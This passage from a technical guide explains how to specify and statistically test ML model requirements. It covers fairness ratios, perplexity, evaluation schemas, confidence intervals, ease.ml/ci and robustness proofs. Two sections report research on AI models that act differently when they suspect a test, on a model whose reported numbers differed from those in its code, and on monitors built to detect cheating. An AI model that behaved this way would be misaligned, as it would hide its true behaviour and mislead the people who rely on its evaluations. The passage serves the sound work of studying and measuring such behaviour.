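Their results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the check. The text gives a positive rate of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. They don't reconcile the two ratios or state which outcome is positive.

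The dataset answers the second question. It labels 700 applicants as good credit risks and 300 as bad. It contains 310 women, of whom 109 are bad risks, and 690 men, of whom 191 are. These counts give exactly 35.16% and 27.68%, so the published rates are for bad credit. The same applicants produce a different ratio when the calculation counts good credit:

| Outcome counted | Women | Men | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
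|---|---|---|---|
| Bad credit | 35.16% | 27.68% | 0.787 |
| Good credit | 64.84% | 72.32% | 0.897 |

The four-fifths rule compares the rates at which groups obtain something they want, such as a job. The closest equivalent here is good credit, so the ratio is about 0.90 and the data pass. The 0.787 in the text is a false alarm. The 0.818 in the table matches neither calculation. It might come from a subset of the applicants, such as the training set, but Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not explain it.

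The order of the division matters too. To get 0.787 from the bad-credit rates, the program has to divide the men's rate by the women's. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives 1.27, which is above the limit of 0.80. The check would then pass however badly women fared, because a higher rate of bad credit among women would raise the ratio further.

A difference between rates avoids part of this problem, because the gap between women and men is 7.5 percentage points whether the calculation counts good credit or bad. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues use such a difference for the trained model's predictions, with a limit of 10 points. The original data would have met that limit, even though the published ratio of 0.787 misses the limit set for the ratio. Data on the same 1,000 applicants can therefore pass or fail a test of "gender fairness", depending on the formula and which outcome it counts.

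### One name for several formulas

Sometimes the same word covers several formulas. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower values are better. The calculation adds up a penalty, called the loss, for every piece of text the model found unlikely, then divides by the length of the text and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(total loss / *N*)

*N* can be the number of words or the number of tokens, the fragments into which a model splits its text. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. It would meet a requirement that perplexity be at most 8 only if *N* is the number of tokens.

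The choice also affects comparisons between models, because each model may split text differently. An older model, OPT-6.7B, scores 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. Llama-2-7B's score is about half of OPT's per token and about 72% of it per word. Words are the fairer unit here because they don't depend on how either model splits the text.

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools, and the software around the model can change the result as much as the model does. This software, called a scaffold, determines which tools the model has and what information it receives at each step. In the records that Batzner and colleagues analysed, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 77.8% of a set of tasks on reproducing published research with the scaffold Claude Code, and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent (51.1%) than with Claude Code (42.2%). Recording any of these figures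 as the accuracy of the model alone would be misleading. A specification for an agent should name the scaffold the product will use, and the test should use the same one.

### The Every Eval Ever schema

*Every Eval Ever* is an attempt to record such details in a common form. It consists of a schema (a list of permitted fields and their types) and a public collection of results that follow it. Harness logs, leaderboards and papers report results differently, so volunteers have written programs that convert them to the schema. By May 2026, the collection held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

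Each record describes one test run of one model and has nine top-level fields.

| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | yes | version of the schema, such as 0.2.2 |
| `evaluation_id` | yes | identifier for the run |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | no | when the test ran |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | yes | when someone created the record |
| `source_metadata` | yes | who produced the result, whether it comes from a document or a direct run, and how the tester is related to the developer |
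| `eval_library` | yes | name and version of the harness |
| `model_info` | yes | the model, its developer, and the service or software that ran it |
| `evaluation_results` | yes | a list with one entry for each measured value |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | no | a pointer to a file of individual examples, with its checksum and number of rows |

The measured values are in `evaluation_results`. Each entry there has seven fields of its own.

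| Field | Required | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluation_result_id` | no | identifier that links individual examples to this value |
| `evaluation_name` | yes | name of the benchmark or task |
| `source_data` | yes | the dataset: a web address, a dataset on the Hugging Face platform, or a private one |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | no | when this value was produced, if the run took place in stages |
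| `metric_config` | yes | whether lower is better, the type of score, its range and any parameters |
| `score_details` | yes | the value, with its uncertainty if known |
| `generation_config` | no | settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, their maximum length and the tools available |

The optional file of individual examples has one row per example. Seven fields identify the row: `schema_version`, `evaluation_id`, `evaluation_result_id`, `model_id`, `evaluation_name`, `sample_id` and `sample_hash`. `sample_hash` is computed from the question and its reference answer, so it can expose the kind of mix-up that spoiled the Entity-Matching comparison. `interaction_type` records whether the model answered once, held a conversation or acted as an agent. `input` holds the question, and either `output` or `messages` holds what the model produced. `answer_attribution` shows where in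 the output the software found the answer, and `evaluation` gives the mark. Four more fields, `token_usage`, `performance`, `error` and `metadata`, can record token counts, delays, failures and labels.

Most of the items in a measurement definition have an obvious place here. The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B become two valid records with different entries under `eval_library`, so a reader can see why they differ. Population and aggregation, however, have no top-level fields. The garden's team could store the rose and succulent results as separate entries and the lowest value as a third. It would be better to keep the individual examples too, with each one's garden section under `metadata`. Anyone could then recalculate the pooled figure, the average across sections or the lowest section result, whichever the requirement turns out to mean.

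The schema has few required fields because its designers wanted to include old results whose details nobody had kept. Many entries are therefore incomplete. Averaged across the 31 formats, weighted equally, 77% of results identify the metric, 30% give the number of examples behind the uncertainty estimate, and 23% give the temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are. The inference platform, the service that ran the model, is unknown for more than 98% of all results.

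That trade is sensible for a public archive that gets most of its results from papers, but not for a team that tests its own model and knows every setting when it runs the test. Such a team could adopt the schema and make more of the fields compulsory. It would also have to store the requirement elsewhere, because *Every Eval Ever* records a model's score but has no dedicated field for the required score.

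### Whether the number captures the property

A team can define a measurement completely and still measure the wrong thing. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measurement captures the intended concept. The question arises for concepts such as fairness, robustness and reasoning ability, which cannot be observed directly and have to be inferred from something else.

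The flower app's requirements use a clearly poor proxy for response time. Brower-Sinning and colleagues limit the model to 30% of the processor's capacity on the garden's loaned devices "to ensure reasonable response time". A very slow model can stay within that limit, while one that uses 90% of the processor for a fifth of a second exceeds it. Forcing a model to use less of the processor would normally make it slower. The limit may be useful for leaving room for the device's other programs, but a team that cares about response time should measure it directly.

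The app's fairness measurement sets a floor of 90% accuracy in every section, which guarantees decent service everywhere but doesn't measure equal treatment. A model with 99% accuracy on roses and 90% on succulents passes even though its error rate is ten times as high on succulents, while a model with 89% on both fails despite treating the sections identically. The floor is right if the garden wants a minimum standard, but equal treatment requires a limit on the gap between sections, probably in addition to the floor.

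To measure robustness to blur, Brower-Sinning and colleagues blur test pictures with an image-editing program at three strengths. This artificial blur may not resemble the blur in visitors' pictures, which occurs when a hand shakes, the flower moves in the wind or the camera focuses on the background. Their test for a lost colour channel is more convincing, since deleting the red values from a picture is very close to what the faulty device does. The team could check the blur test by collecting fifty pictures that really came out blurred and seeing whether the model is about as accurate on them as on the artificially blurred ones.

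Despite its name, the credit example measures the historical dataset. Its disparate-impact figure comes from the dataset's labels, before any training, so it describes past applicants. A developer can use it as a warning about what a model might learn, but a model trained on the data could treat women better or worse than the ratio implies. Only measuring the model's predictions can show which.

For language-model benchmarks, the gap between concept and number is often wider because their names refer to broad abilities such as knowledge or reasoning. The model's knowledge did not change between the two MMLU harnesses, so the 15-point difference in scores came from how each program elicited and read its answers, and at least one of the scores reflected something besides knowledge. A model can also do well because the test questions were in its training data. Useful checks include measuring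 the same ability in a second way to see whether the results agree, and changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer options, to see whether the score changes.

### AI graders

Many requirements on language models concern free text, which a simple formula can't grade. The garden might want its app to write a paragraph about each flower and require that at most 5% of the paragraphs contain a factual error. Botanists could check a few hundred paragraphs, but not every paragraph for every new version of the model, so teams often use another AI model as the grader. The grader is part of the measurement, and replacing it with a newer model changes the measurement even if the question stays the same. *Every Eval Ever* lets teams record the grader's name and instructions under `metric_config`.

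A grader makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some bad paragraphs and wrongly flags some good ones. If *p* is the true share of bad paragraphs, *s* the share of bad ones it catches and *f* the share of good ones it flags, the measured share is

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the grader catches 80% of the bad paragraphs and flags 5% of the good ones. If 100 of 1,000 paragraphs are bad, it flags 80 bad ones and 45 good ones, or 12.5% of the total. The developers then improve the model until only 20 paragraphs in 1,000 are bad. The grader now flags 16 bad ones and 49 good ones, or 6.5%. The model fails the test even though its actual rate of 2% meets the 5% requirement. A model with no bad paragraphs would still score 5%, because the grader flags that share of good ones.

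The team can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates. It subtracts *f* from the measured share and divides the result by *s* − *f*, which gives the true figure of (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2%. People have to mark a sample of the same paragraphs by hand to estimate the error rates. They should repeat this when the app's model changes, because a grader that detects one model's mistakes may miss another's.

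The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed a similar procedure when it used an automated monitor to look for models that cheated in its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases of cheating that staff had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. AISI treats the resulting figures as lower bounds, which is reasonable if false alarms are rare. But a grader's figures aren't always lower bounds. In the paragraph example, the measured share was above the true one both times.

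Human markers also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some transcripts that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed faulty. A closer look showed that the grader was right, and that the numbers in the model's code differed from the ones it reported. A set of hand-marked examples based on the first impression would have counted several correct flags as false alarms.

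AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports pre-release tests of models indicating that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing rests on the basic assumption that a model's behaviour in the test resembles its behaviour in use. Large language models threaten this assumption because they can often distinguish a test from real use, whereas an image classifier cannot detect whether a photograph comes from a visitor or a tester. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that a deceptive model that detects a test could appear harmless during it and act differently once deployed.

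Researchers call this evaluation awareness, but they measure different things under that name. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it.

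Anthropic's measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2 is more demanding. In an automated audit, an AI investigator with access to the model's internal state examined each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is a good one, because a transcript counts towards the 43% whether suspicion made the model's choice safer or less safe.

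A tester can measure how a hint affects behaviour by running the same task with and without the hint. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single task that was obviously a trap. Still, a test report that gave only the 7% figure would have made the model look much better than one that gave only the 34% figure.

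*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. The study compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose in their output. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but naming the test's real purpose or a false one changed it substantially, in opposite directions.

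These results may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and revealed that it was about behaviour, which comes close to naming its real purpose. That kind of hint mattered in the OpenAI study. The models also differ, so this is only a possible explanation, but it suggests that a specification should treat what a model can infer about a test's purpose as one of the test's settings.

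A team could require the same safety measurement under two or three descriptions of the task and limit how much the results may differ. A comparison with real use, like the one Hsu and Arnesen made, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on guessing which hints the model detects. But it requires records of the model in use, which a team won't yet have when deciding whether to release a new model.

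## Deciding whether a measured value passes

Suppose the garden's team tests the flower model on 200 photographs from the rose garden, and it identifies 184 of them (92%) correctly. The requirement is at least 90%, so the comparison `0.92 >= 0.90` returns a pass. This comparison uses the measured value, but the garden cares about the true value, which is the share of all visitors' rose photographs that the model would identify correctly. Nobody can observe the true value directly, so the 200 photographs only provide an estimate, and another 200 would probably give a slightly different one.

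A model with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 23% chance of getting at least 180 of 200 photographs right. It would then pass a condition on the measured value despite being inadequate.

### How far off the measured value could be

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true values. If a team repeated its test many times with new photographs, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. For *k* correct answers out of *n*, with *p* = *k*/*n*, the Wilson score interval has the ends

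(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, uses the same formula with *z* = 1.645 for 90% intervals. For 184 out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 87.4% to 95.0%. The test has not established that the model meets the 90% requirement, and it has not shown that the model misses it either.

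The lower end reaches 90% only if the model gets at least 189 of the 200 right. The team could also take more photographs. If the model gets 805 of 875 right, its score is still 92%, and the lower end just reaches 90%.

Many reports use a simpler interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT) and works well for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, however few questions there were. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The Wilson interval for 20 correct out of 20 runs from 83.9% to 100%. A garden section needs at least 35 photographs for the interval's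 lower end to reach 90%, even if the model gets them all right.

These formulas assume that the photographs are independent. Five photographs of the same rose bush provide less information than photographs of five different bushes, because a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on a mathematics benchmark that contains many variants of each problem. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only 51% of the time.

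A standard correction divides the number of examples by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of examples per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. If the 200 photographs show 40 bushes five times each and ρ is 0.5, they give about as much information as 67 independent photographs. The interval around a measured 92% then runs from about 83% to 96%. Qiu found that teams can often estimate ρ from earlier results. On a set of programming tasks, ten earlier submissions were enough to plan the test of a typical new submission.

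### Pass, fail or undecided

If the measured value is an interval, the model passes when the whole interval is at or above 90% and fails when the whole interval is below 90%. Otherwise the result is undecided. The garden still has to decide whether to release the model, so the specification needs a rule for undecided cases, and this rule determines who bears the risk.

If an undecided result counts as a fail, the developers bear most of the risk. A model with a true accuracy of 92% has only about a 12% chance of getting the 189 correct answers it needs, so they would usually have to keep testing a model that was already good enough. If an undecided result counts as a pass, the visitors bear the risk. A model then fails only if it gets 171 or fewer answers right, so one with a true accuracy of 86% would pass more often than not.

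A person can also decide the unclear cases. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release check for systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. The program estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by a meaningful margin (three percentage points by default). It blocks the release if the probability is at least 80%, sends it to a reviewer if it is between 50% and 80%, and otherwise approves it. These defaults would approve a version with a 45% chance of being worse by that margin, although the paper describes its treatment of uncertain cases as conservative.

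### Conditions in ease.ml/ci

Software teams often use continuous integration, in which every change to the code triggers a set of automated tests. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) extends this practice to models. In ease.ml/ci, a user writes a condition in a small language, and the system calculates how many labelled examples are needed to test it. It then tests each new model a developer submits and returns a pass or fail.

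Conditions can use three variables:

- `n` is the accuracy of the new model.
- `o` is the accuracy of the old model.
- `d` is the share of examples on which their predictions differ.

The grammar is short. An expression adds or subtracts these variables and can multiply them by constants. A clause compares an expression with a constant, using `>` or `<`, and gives an error tolerance after `+/-`. A condition consists of one or more clauses that must all hold, joined by `/\`. For example:

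```
n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01 /\ d < 0.1 +/- 0.01
```

This condition requires the new model to be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one and to change fewer than 10% of its predictions. The language has no variables for memory or response time. It also has no way to refer to the worst garden section, so a team would need a separate script for each section.

The user also sets a reliability, written 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable probability that the test gives a wrong answer. A script for the garden might contain these lines:

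```
condition   : n > 0.90 +/- 0.01
reliability : 0.9999
mode        : fp-free
adaptivity  : full
steps       : 32
```

The clause is True if the measured accuracy is above 0.91, False if it is below 0.89, and Unknown otherwise. Unknown counts as a fail in `fp-free` mode, which avoids false passes, and as a pass in `fn-free` mode, which avoids false failures.

With this tolerance, a model that passes in `fp-free` mode almost certainly has a true accuracy above 0.90, but a model needs a true accuracy of about 0.92 to be nearly sure of passing. In `fn-free` mode, a model above 0.90 is almost certain to pass, but one at 0.88 might pass too. Renggli and colleagues associate `fn-free` with minimum-accuracy conditions, which their users wanted mostly to catch accidents such as a badly broken model. The garden wants to guarantee visitors 90% accuracy, so it should choose `fp-free`.

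### How many labels a test needs

The basic calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. If *N* independent values each lie within a range of width *r*, the probability that their average exceeds the true value by more than ε is at most exp(−2*N*ε²/*r*²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *r*² ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

For accuracy, each answer is either 0 or 1, so *r* is 1. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a reliability of 0.9999, *N* is 9.21/0.0002, or just over 46,000 labels for one model. Halving the tolerance quadruples this number, while making the test ten times less likely to be wrong adds only about 11,500 labels. The formula limits errors in one direction, which is enough to limit false passes. Limiting errors in both directions would take about 49,500 labels.

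Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide tolerance because it holds whatever the model's true accuracy is. For 200 photographs and 95% reliability, the tolerance is 8.7 percentage points, whereas the lower end of the Wilson interval was only 4.6 points below the measured value.

To test the difference in accuracy between two models, `n - o`, the basic method estimates each accuracy separately and divides the tolerance between them, which requires about four times as many labels as testing one model.

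### Why each verdict weakens a test set

A developer who learns each verdict can use it to choose the next model. Suppose she discards every change that fails and keeps the rest. Some changes pass only because they happen to suit the test photographs. After many rounds, the model may do better on those photographs than on new ones.

Renggli and colleagues account for this by counting the models she could arrive at. If she learns only whether each model passed, her next choice can depend only on her starting point and the verdicts so far. After *H* verdicts there are at most 2^*H* possible histories, or about 4.3 billion for 32 tests. The system protects against errors in all of them by replacing δ with δ/2^*H*:

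*N* = (*H* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2ε²

For 32 tests at 0.9999 reliability, this gives 6,279 labels with a tolerance of 0.05 and 156,955 with a tolerance of 0.01. The number of histories is enormous, but the formula uses only its logarithm, so reusing one large test set still takes far fewer labels than collecting a new set for each model. With a tolerance of 0.01, 32 separate sets would need about two million labels in total.

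The `adaptivity` setting offers two other choices. With `none`, the system sends the verdicts to somebody else, so the developer cannot adapt to them, and the system divides δ by only 32. With `firstChange`, the developer sees the verdicts, but the team replaces the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then every verdict has been a fail, so there is only one possible history at each step and the system again divides δ by 32. Developers can use a retired test set to build later models.

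The labels needed for 32 tests at 0.9999 reliability are as follows.

| Tolerance | Accuracy, verdicts withheld | Accuracy, verdicts released | Improvement, verdicts withheld | Improvement, verdicts released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 634 | 1,570 | 2,674 | 6,417 |
| 0.05 | 2,536 | 6,279 | 10,696 | 25,668 |
| 0.025 | 10,141 | 25,113 | 42,782 | 102,670 |
| 0.01 | 63,381 | 156,955 | 267,385 | 641,684 |

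Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. A botanist telling similar succulents apart would probably take longer. The guarantee also assumes that the developer sees only the verdicts. If she sees the exact score or the photographs the model got wrong, the number of possible histories is much larger and the calculation no longer applies.

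*AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving AI agents through successive releases, uses a separate test set only once, after development ends, and never to decide on a release. This gives a clean final estimate but doesn't protect the release decisions, which rely on other data.

### Cutting the cost

ease.ml/ci saves the most labelling by comparing the old and new models' predictions. A program can measure `d` on unlabelled photographs, since it only has to check whether the two models gave the same answer. If they differ on at most 10% of photographs, any difference in accuracy comes from that 10%, because on the rest both models are right or both are wrong.

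The difference in accuracy therefore varies much less than Hoeffding's worst case. Bennett's inequality takes this into account. If the share of changed predictions is at most *p* and the verdicts are withheld, the test needs

*N* = ln(4*H*/δ) / (*p* · *h*(ε/*p*)), where *h*(*u*) = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) − *u*

With *p* = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, 32 tests require about 29,000 examples if the verdicts are withheld and 67,000 if they are released. Without this optimisation, the tests would require 267,385 and 641,684.

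The team needs even fewer labels if it labels only the photographs on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues calculate that each new model would then need 2,188 labels, about three hours' work at five seconds per label. That figure leaves out the correction for repeated tests, which raises it to about 6,800 labels per model when 32 verdicts are released.

They also tried the system on eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text. For seven comparisons with a tolerance of two percentage points and a reliability of 0.998, Hoeffding's inequality required 44,268 labels. The competition's 5,509 test items were enough for the optimised version, provided the verdicts were withheld from the developers. All three conditions they tried selected the seventh model. Although the eighth model scored higher on the developers' own data, the seventh scored higher on the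 test data.

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, develops the same idea into a test of whether an update has made a model worse. The test sometimes needs no labels. If unlabelled data show that the old and new models disagree on at most 1% of photographs, the new one can be at most one percentage point less accurate.

### The blur requirement

The flower app must identify slightly blurry photographs at the same rate as sharp ones. Brower-Sinning and colleagues use the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the results for artificially blurred photographs with those for sharp ones, and they treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as significant. They use the same test for photographs with a missing colour channel. The model presumably passes if the test finds no significant difference.

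The rank-sum test combines the results from both groups, ranks them, and checks whether one group's results tend to rank higher. For answers that are simply right or wrong, this amounts to comparing two proportions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. A large p-value means that the results are compatible with equal rates, but they may be just as compatible with a serious drop. The size of the test therefore has a perverse effect:

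| Sharp photographs correct | Blurred photographs correct | Approximate p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.12 | pass |
| 1,840 of 2,000 (92%) | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 0.03 | fail |

A 20-point drop passes because the test is too small to detect it reliably, while a two-point drop fails. The team could improve its chances of passing by testing fewer photographs.

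*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) calls this kind of rule "no detected harm". In its example, the new model is 20 percentage points worse than the old one, the permitted drop is five points, and the estimate has a standard error of ten points. The no-detected-harm rule would release the model about 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence that the drop is within five points would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

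To show equality for practical purposes, the team has to state in advance the largest difference it would accept, called the margin, because almost any result could pass if the team chose the margin afterwards. An equivalence test then applies two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop larger than the margin and the other to rule out a rise larger than that. The garden would accept a model that did better on blurred photographs, so it needs only the test against a drop, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test.

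Suppose the garden accepts a drop in accuracy of up to five percentage points. The model gets 184 of 200 sharp photographs right and 178 of their blurred copies. Blurring turned ten right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. The measured drop is three points, and the rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the model passes the original requirement. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the drop is about six points, so these results don't rule out an unacceptable drop, and the outcome under the new requirement is undecided.

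This calculation uses the fact that each blurred photograph is a copy of a sharp one. The rank-sum test treats the two sets as unrelated and ignores which individual answers changed. For paired results, Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses the sample-size formula

*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)² *q* / *m*²

where *q* is the share of examples on which the two results differ and *m* is the margin. It assumes that the true difference is zero. With *q* = 0.07 and *m* = 0.05, the garden needs 174 photographs to have an 80% chance of passing the one-sided test. If blurring really causes a three-point drop, only two points of the margin remain, and the team needs about 1,080.

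Singh also uses the formula for two-sided equivalence tests, where it is too optimistic. Because the model has to pass in both directions, the chance of success is only 60%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more examples. This doesn't weaken Singh's main finding, which is that none of 16 published claims of equivalence between a compressed language model and the original stated a numerical margin in advance.

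The two kinds of test can also give different results in the other direction, when a difference is statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the languages for four models, yet all four pass an equivalence test with a margin of ten percentage points. The differences were at most 4.8 points. Whether ten points is a sensible margin depends on what the scores are for.

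### Several conditions at once

The garden requires the model to pass in every section, so the team also has to decide how reliable each separate test must be. ease.ml/ci divides δ equally among the clauses of a condition. This makes sense for avoiding false failures, because a good model fails overall if any one of its tests gives the wrong result.

Preventing false passes doesn't require this division. If the model is inadequate in the succulent garden, it can be released only if it wrongly passes the succulent test. If that test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of releasing the model is at most 5%, however many other sections there are. Zhang and colleagues use this argument to test every group of examples at the full 5% level. In a simulation with 32 groups, one of them just beyond the permitted drop, the model passed their exact test in 2.6% of trials. It passed a no-detected-harm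 rule adjusted for the number of groups in 99.7%, because the adjustment made harm even harder to detect.

Adding conditions makes it harder for good models to pass. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of six sections and the results are independent, it passes all six only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained small networks to read handwritten digits. With only 35 to 37 test examples per digit and a permitted drop of three points, none of their new models passed. The procedure kept the old model every time, even in a set of runs where further training had raised average accuracy.

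Testing several candidate models and releasing any that passes creates the opposite problem, since each added candidate is another chance for a model to pass by luck. In a simulation with 100 candidates, all slightly worse than permitted, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. A team can also use other data to choose one candidate and test only that one.

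A specification also needs a rule for conditions that nobody has tested. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release check that requires all four of its conditions to pass and counts any missing measurement as a fail. One condition allows accuracy on a fixed set of general tasks to fall by at most two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues warn that such allowances can accumulate. If ten successive releases each lose two points relative to the one before, the last is 20 points worse than the original. Comparing every release with the same fixed model avoids this.

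### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Teams have to choose all these sample sizes before testing begins. They would often prefer to label a few photographs at a time and stop once the answer is clear, but with an ordinary test this raises the chance of a false alarm. If they check for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, that chance is about 14%.

One solution is to treat the test as a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the model's accuracy is at most 90%. For example, each correct answer might multiply the money by 1.05 and each wrong answer by 0.55. At 90% accuracy, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the team can't expect to gain. If the claim is true, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The team can therefore check after every photograph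 and pass the model as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass.

The method saves a lot of work on clear cases, but close ones still need many photographs. A model that gets every photograph right would pass after 62. With the best choice of bet, a model with 96% accuracy would need about 120 photographs on average, and one with 92% would need about 1,260.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses such bets to decide whether an update has improved a model, worsened it, or changed its accuracy by no more than a set tolerance. An AI judge predicts which version answered each question correctly, and the method uses these predictions to choose which questions people should label. A poor judge slows the test but doesn't invalidate its error guarantee, because the human labels correct the judge's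 predictions. In eight comparisons on a multiple-choice benchmark, labelling questions at random without the judge required 5.4 times as many labels on average. The guarantee covers only the questions in the chosen pool, so the pool has to represent real use. A team that tests many updates needs a further correction for the number of tests.

Some users of ease.ml/ci wanted to require that a new model be among the five best in the project's history, but the tool's specification language could not express this condition. *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) provides a sequential test for this kind of condition. The test stops running models whose results no longer affect the decision and resumes them if they matter again. With 15 models and a cutoff of five, it needed 46% to 68% fewer model runs on average than an earlier sequential method that could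 also drop models.

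## Requirements written as logical formulas

A team can write a requirement as a logical formula when it must hold for every input in a region, like the earlier requirement on blurred medical images. Statistical tests can't establish that such a requirement holds. The evidence is instead either a proof of the formula or a counterexample, which is an input that violates it.

### Local robustness

The most common requirement of this kind is local robustness, which means that a small change to an input must not change the model's answer. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write it as

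∀*x*′. ‖*x* − *x*′‖ ≤ ε ⟹ *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′)

- *x* is the original input, such as one photograph of a rose stored as a list of numbers.
- *x*′ is an altered version of it, and ∀ means "for every".
- ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the size of the change, often the largest change to any single number in the list.
- ε is the largest change the requirement covers.
- ⟹ means "implies", so the formula demands nothing of pictures that differ by more than ε.
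- *f*(*x*) is the model's answer, here the name of a flower.

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, and developers often rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. With ε = 1/255, each value may go up or down by one step on the original scale. A tiny picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so there are about 10^1465 altered pictures, far too many to test.

The robustness formula doesn't include the correct label, so a model that labels every picture a rose satisfies it. A specification therefore needs a separate requirement on accuracy. The formula also covers only images close to one photograph, so the specification has to list all the photographs it applies to.

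### A proof by interval arithmetic

A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and applies a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Consider a network with one neuron:

*y* = ReLU(2*a* − *b*) + 1

Suppose that *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic follows the smallest and largest possible values through the calculation:

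1. 2*a* lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. 2*a* − *b* lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
3. ReLU changes nothing, because the whole range is positive.
4. After adding 1, *y* lies between 1.5 and 2.1.

This proves that the requirement "*y* is at most 2.5" holds for every permitted pair of inputs. The requirement "*y* is at most 2.0" fails, and the counterexample is *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1, where *y* is 2.1.

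The counterexample is necessary because a range that extends past the limit doesn't prove a failure. Suppose the network instead returns ReLU(2*a* − *b*) − *a*. Interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from one between 0.5 and 1.1, which gives a range from −0.1 to 0.7. The true range is only 0.1 to 0.5, because the expression simplifies to *a* − *b*. Interval arithmetic can't prove that the output is at most 0.6 because it treats the two terms as independent, even though both contain *a*.

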